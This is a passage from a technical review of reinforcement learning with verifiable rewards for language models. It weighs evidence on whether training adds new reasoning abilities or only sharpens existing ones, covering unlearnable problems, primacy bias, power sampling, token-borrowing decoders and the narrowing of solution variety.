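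*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* summarises this work as showing that models learned to solve families of problems on which they initially had no successes, provided that the reward was finer than pass or fail, such as credit for each test a program passes. If one program in a group of eight passes three tests out of ten and the others pass none, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get if it passed all ten. The model can then improve in small steps before any program passes every test. Such rewards draw more information from the checker without showing the model a solution.

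This is stronger evidence for new abilities than a higher score on a mathematics benchmark, because the base model had almost no chance of producing the solutions and training made them common. However, the result depends on rewarding intermediate steps, and a mathematics problem graded only on its final number has none to reward.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual skills through supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine those skills. For example, a model might know how to reverse a string and how to double each letter, but not how to do one after the other reliably. Reinforcement learning can make such a problem solvable by teaching the model to combine operations it already knows.

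Some of the disagreement about whether training creates new abilities comes from this difference between steps and whole problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It has about a one in a million chance of solving the problem, so even 1,000 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, which fits the description of sharpening, but the model can now solve in a few attempts a problem that was out of reach in practice. On a three-step problem, the base model would already succeed 12.5% of the time, so the same training would only make success more frequent.

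Many of the problems that reinforcement learning "fixes" are short ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. With normal sampling, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But grade-school word problems need few steps, so they are the least likely to reveal the gains that training might bring on longer problems.

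### Problems that stay unsolved after a correct rollout

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* reports that a first success is often not enough, because the model doesn't learn from it. The paper calls a problem hard if the model solves it less than 10% of the time before training. It calls a hard problem "unlearnable" if training produced at least one correct rollout but the final success rate, measured with 32 samples, was still below 10%. Each model in the table had three training runs, and a problem counts as improved or unlearnable only if the result was the same in all three.

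| Model | Hard problems that improved | Unlearnable | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rarity of correct rollouts doesn't seem to fully explain why the model fails to learn these problems. The researchers sampled more responses and reused old correct ones so that every group contained exactly one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, but the model still improved faster on the learnable problems than on the unlearnable ones. Raising the clipping limit, removing the KL penalty, training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 rollouts, and fine-tuning on correct responses from another model didn't close the gap either.

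On unlearnable problems, the model often reached the right answer through incoherent or mistaken reasoning, which may partly explain why it didn't learn from its correct rollouts. Reinforcing a lucky guess teaches the model little that would help it succeed again. The gradients from these rollouts were also less similar to those from other problems, so training on other problems could do little to help. Additional pretraining on relevant material before reinforcement learning made the gradients more similar, but adding variants of the problems during reinforcement learning did not.

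A later reanalysis suggests that "unlearnable" is too strong a word, because the model still improved on these problems, though more slowly than on the others. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 MATH problems and tracked the problem groups from the original study. The success rate rose by 4.2 points per 100 steps on the unlearnable problems, 11.2 on the learnable ones and 38 on the easy ones.

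The list of unlearnable problems was also unstable. The original rule for combining runs selected 74 problems, a different rule selected 228 from the same candidates, and each single run selected about 148. Most of the disagreement between runs came from sampling noise, since testing the same checkpoint twice reproduced about 81% of it. Of 218 problems that the original rule had removed because a run never solved them, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

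Chakma and colleagues found that the difference in gradients was partly a measurement effect too. Hard problems produce fewer correct rollouts, which makes their average gradients noisier and less similar to others. In the original comparison, the gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar as those of unlearnable ones, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when both groups had the same number of correct rollouts. Chakma and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their training runs, a much lower limit than in the original study, so the exact rates may not carry over. The slower learning remains in both studies, and its cause is unclear.

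The noise also affects methods that treat hard problems differently. With 8 to 16 samples per problem, two attempts to list the hard problems overlapped by only 63% to 73%. Reaching 90% would take about 242 samples per problem. A method such as NuRL, which adds a hint after one all-wrong group, will therefore often give hints on problems the model could have solved alone. This leads to some unnecessary sampling but is less serious than labelling a problem unlearnable and dropping it.

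### Why familiar and unfamiliar tasks differ

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning extends coverage on unfamiliar puzzles but often reduces it in mathematics. Primacy bias is the tendency of early training to limit what a model learns later.

The bias appeared in an experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In pretraining, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. GRPO then rewarded correct labels. When GRPO training began from the pretrained network, coverage eventually shrank whether the new examples were mostly common digits, mostly rare ones or an even mixture, but it didn't shrink when training began from random parameters. Training mostly on rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones.

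Similarly, training language models on a mixture of problems mostly improved their performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems added little to the average score but extended coverage the most, until prolonged training on them made the model forget easier problems. The trained models also stayed close to a linear approximation of the base model, which means training had hardly changed the internal features they rely on. They would then improve slowly on problems that need different features.

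On this account, whether training raises or lowers pass@k depends on how much the base model can already solve. A model that can barely solve a new kind of puzzle has little to forget, so new successes raise pass@k, which fits ProRL's better results on some synthetic puzzles. In mathematics, the base model already solves many problems occasionally, and forgetting some of them can outweigh the new successes. However, the digit experiment doesn't involve step-by-step reasoning, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in language models.

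### Solved research problems

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

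These results show that modern AI systems can find solutions nobody had written down, but not what reinforcement learning contributed. No public pass@k curves appear to compare the models behind these proofs with their base models. The systems also benefit from larger pretrained models, long computation, and in some cases multiple agents and programs that check proofs.

For a fair comparison, the base model would need the same tools and a similar amount of computation, and even then the result might not settle the question. If the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular proof, it would need about 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of producing it at least once, and each attempt might take as much time and computation as the successful run.

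## Where in a response the gain arises, and what decoding can recover

The remedies in earlier sections all change training. If the base model can already produce the solutions, better sampling might match the trained model's accuracy without losing coverage. Testing this also helps to show what training contributes.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw responses from a "power distribution", which gives each response y a probability proportional to

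π_base(y)^α.

With α = 4, a response that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no checker and no training. If it matched GRPO, the base model's probabilities would be enough to explain GRPO's gain, which would strongly support the view that training only sharpens.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token separately. Suppose opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single response, while opening B has probability 0.6 and leads to three responses, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With α = 2, the response after A gets a weight of 0.16 and each response after B gets 0.04, so the power distribution starts with A 57% of the time. At the matching temperature of 0.5, the model starts with A only 31% of the time.

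Computing the power distribution exactly would require summing over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their algorithm writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. It does this ten times per block, which multiplies the number of generated tokens by about nine. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a faster version that takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling.

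On MATH500, power sampling raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k. However, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raised pass@1 to 69.0%, which is about three-quarters of power sampling's gain.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical samplers don't reach the power distribution. On Qwen2.5-7B, one such sampler scored 70.6% on MATH500. A much simpler method, which generates 16 responses in parallel and repeatedly keeps copies of the four most probable, scored 70.0%.

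Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4%, compared with 75.4% with a low temperature. The version without instruction tuning collapsed to producing very short responses, because every extra token makes a response less probable. Stronger sharpening lowered pass@k, but mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised it at large k. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the best α differs from question to question.

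### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and evaluated it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling did not consistently improve scores. It scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025, while always taking the base model's most likely token scored 16.7% and 13.3%. On an 8B model, it did worse than ordinary sampling on both exams. The sampler may be part of the problem, since the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

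Zhang and colleagues then built a decoder, RL-Replace, that runs both models on the same text. When the two models have the same most likely next token, the decoder samples from the base model. When they differ, at about 4% of positions, it writes the trained model's most likely token. The table compares RL-Replace with simpler changes to the base model, using 16 responses per problem.

| Decoding | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of GRPO's pass@1 gain |
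|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's most likely token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH500, RL-Replace recovered 86% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

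Even 4% amounts to about 250 tokens in an average response. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes after it, and RL-Replace's responses are nearly twice as long as the base model's.

In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were words such as "Wait", which often introduce a check. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit of such words depends on where they appear.

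The next table gives pass@k in per cent for larger numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 4B RL-Replace | 8B base | 8B trained | 8B RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 28.3 | 27.2 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 57.4 | 58.3 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

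By 256 attempts, both base models had caught up with their trained versions, while RL-Replace was ahead of the base and trained models. Its lead over the 4B trained model was 6.1 points, or about seven problems, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. The interval for its lead over the base model just included zero. Choosing between the two models once per response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.5%. The two models therefore have to be combined within a response to get the full gain. Some of the lead could still come from lucky guesses, since RL-Replace's final answers were more varied than the trained model's.

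RL-Replace's lead also disappears when the two methods are compared at equal computation. RL-Replace runs both models for every token, and the 256-attempt run on the 4B pair took about 1,012 GPU-hours. The trained model alone can make 256 attempts with roughly the computation RL-Replace needs for 128. With those numbers of attempts, RL-Replace scores 61.0% and the trained model 61.4% on the 4B pair, and they score 64.2% and 66.8% on the 8B pair. RL-Replace also requires a model that has already been trained, so Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool.

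### How much the opening words explain

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) got much more from the opening than the 35% that "Alright" recovered on AIME. Fixing only the first two tokens of each response raised Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on MATH500, compared with 75% for its version trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%. They chose each model's opening without using correct answers, by testing 20 that the model was already likely to use and selecting the one that led to the most consistent final answers.

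Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

The effect arises because the base model learned from examples, before any reinforcement learning, to associate the opening word with a style of reasoning. Olmo's opening ends in "Okay", which also begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of its training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a shortened version of the stage. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

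AIME's difficulty doesn't fully explain why "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain there, because the fixed opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to its trained version's level on AIME 2024. That version had trained on the easier MATH problems, so there may have been less of a gain to match. Wang and colleagues also allowed almost four times as many tokens per response.

### Narrowing at the start of a response

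When training makes some openings rarer, the solutions that follow them also become rarer. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, because a program can list every valid solution. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, some solutions begin "4 ×" and others "5 −". A model can miss a group either because it never starts that way or because it does but then makes a mistake.

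The study covered a PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B, using 150 problems, and a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 135, with 320 responses per problem. The last column gives the average share of a problem's valid solutions that the model found.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
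| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

These comparisons start from early checkpoints because the base model in the PPO run rarely used the required answer format.

Zhou and Li then tracked the probability the model assigned to valid solutions written by their solver program. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only 1.3 times less likely. GRPO showed the same pattern. Some of the early drop may reflect wording, since the trained model might phrase its openings differently from the solver.

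Supplying the opening is a better test. When Zhou and Li gave the PPO model a valid first number and operation, it completed a solution in that group 21.2% of the time at step 275, up from 11.3% at step 50, so training had made it better at finishing solutions. But it had also stopped starting some of them. For 28 groups, the model had found solutions at step 50 but found none in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, it completed those 53% of the time.

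This also explains some of the lost coverage. By step 275, the model no longer solved 33 problems it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts each. When Zhou and Li inserted a valid opening into its failed attempts, 17.6% of the continuations reached a solution in the intended group.

In Countdown, only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the opening, so the model has little left to get wrong. Yang gave ProRL short openings from correct solutions and found that mathematics problems are harder to recover this way. Zhou and Li likewise found that mistakes later in the response matter more as solutions get longer.

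Partly undoing the training restored some variety. Blending the parameters of nine late layers with their values at step 50 raised the share of valid solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1. Setting the temperature to 1.0 increased the share only to 12.7%, and asking the model for a different method had a similarly small effect.

The narrowing isn't inevitable. Zhou and Li also followed a 7B OLMo-3 model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and finally RLVR. Over these stages, average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the variety of first calculations barely changed. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training preserved the variety.

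### Latent Exploration Decoding

In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) try to recover variety without an earlier checkpoint. They found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 improved accuracy over several attempts for older reasoning models, but often had no effect or lowered it for newer ones. They attribute this to the newer models' final layer, which typically gives more than 90% of the probability to one token, while earlier layers spread it more widely.

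Their method, Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), uses this uncertainty at each token:

1. Take a short list of the final layer's most likely tokens.
2. Convert the hidden states of several earlier layers into probabilities for the same tokens.
3. Add these layers to the final one, one at a time from the last backwards, and keep the combination with the highest entropy.
4. Sample from that combination when the final layer is unsure, and sample normally when it is confident.

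LED applies only to the reasoning before the final answer. The short list is essential, because without it most responses went into endless loops.

Across six benchmarks and three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, LED raised pass@1 by an average of 0.67 points and pass@16 by 0.92. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the largest gain in pass@16, from 90.9% to 92.5%. More than half of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four answer choices. Random guessing would answer such a question correctly at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so the gain may only reflect more varied guesses. On AIME 2024, pass@16 didn't change for any of the models. The tests also didn't include the base models or more than 16 attempts, so they don't show whether LED undoes the flattening.

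LED can also generate the rollouts for GRPO. In one experiment, this raised the trained model's accuracy under ordinary sampling from 42.0% to 43.1%.

### Does training only sharpen?

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning changes few token choices. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared 32-billion-parameter models before and after training. Next-token probabilities barely changed at 83% of positions with DAPO and at 98% with a GRPO-trained model. The largest changes came near the start of responses, and training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that reinforcement learning only selects among existing options. It reports matching the results of reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on the base model's own rollouts at the positions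 where the model is uncertain.

Training does more than generally sharpen the base model. It adds information, from the checker's rewards, about which plausible tokens to prefer. Power sampling favours outputs to which the base model assigns high probability, and that wasn't enough on AIME. Where the base and trained models differed, taking the base model's most likely token also recovered much less of the gain than taking the trained model's.

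This could still make new problems solvable, because small improvements at many steps can add up, as in the earlier 20-step example. But with 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' base models solved about as many AIME problems as the trained ones, so their results show no sign of an overall gain in coverage.

The evidence on where the gain arises comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and number puzzles. The detailed tests of openings and reflective words on AIME cover only one training run of one 4B model. Longer training on more varied tasks could change far more than 4% of the token choices, and some of the useful changes might be to tokens that the base model gives very low probability.
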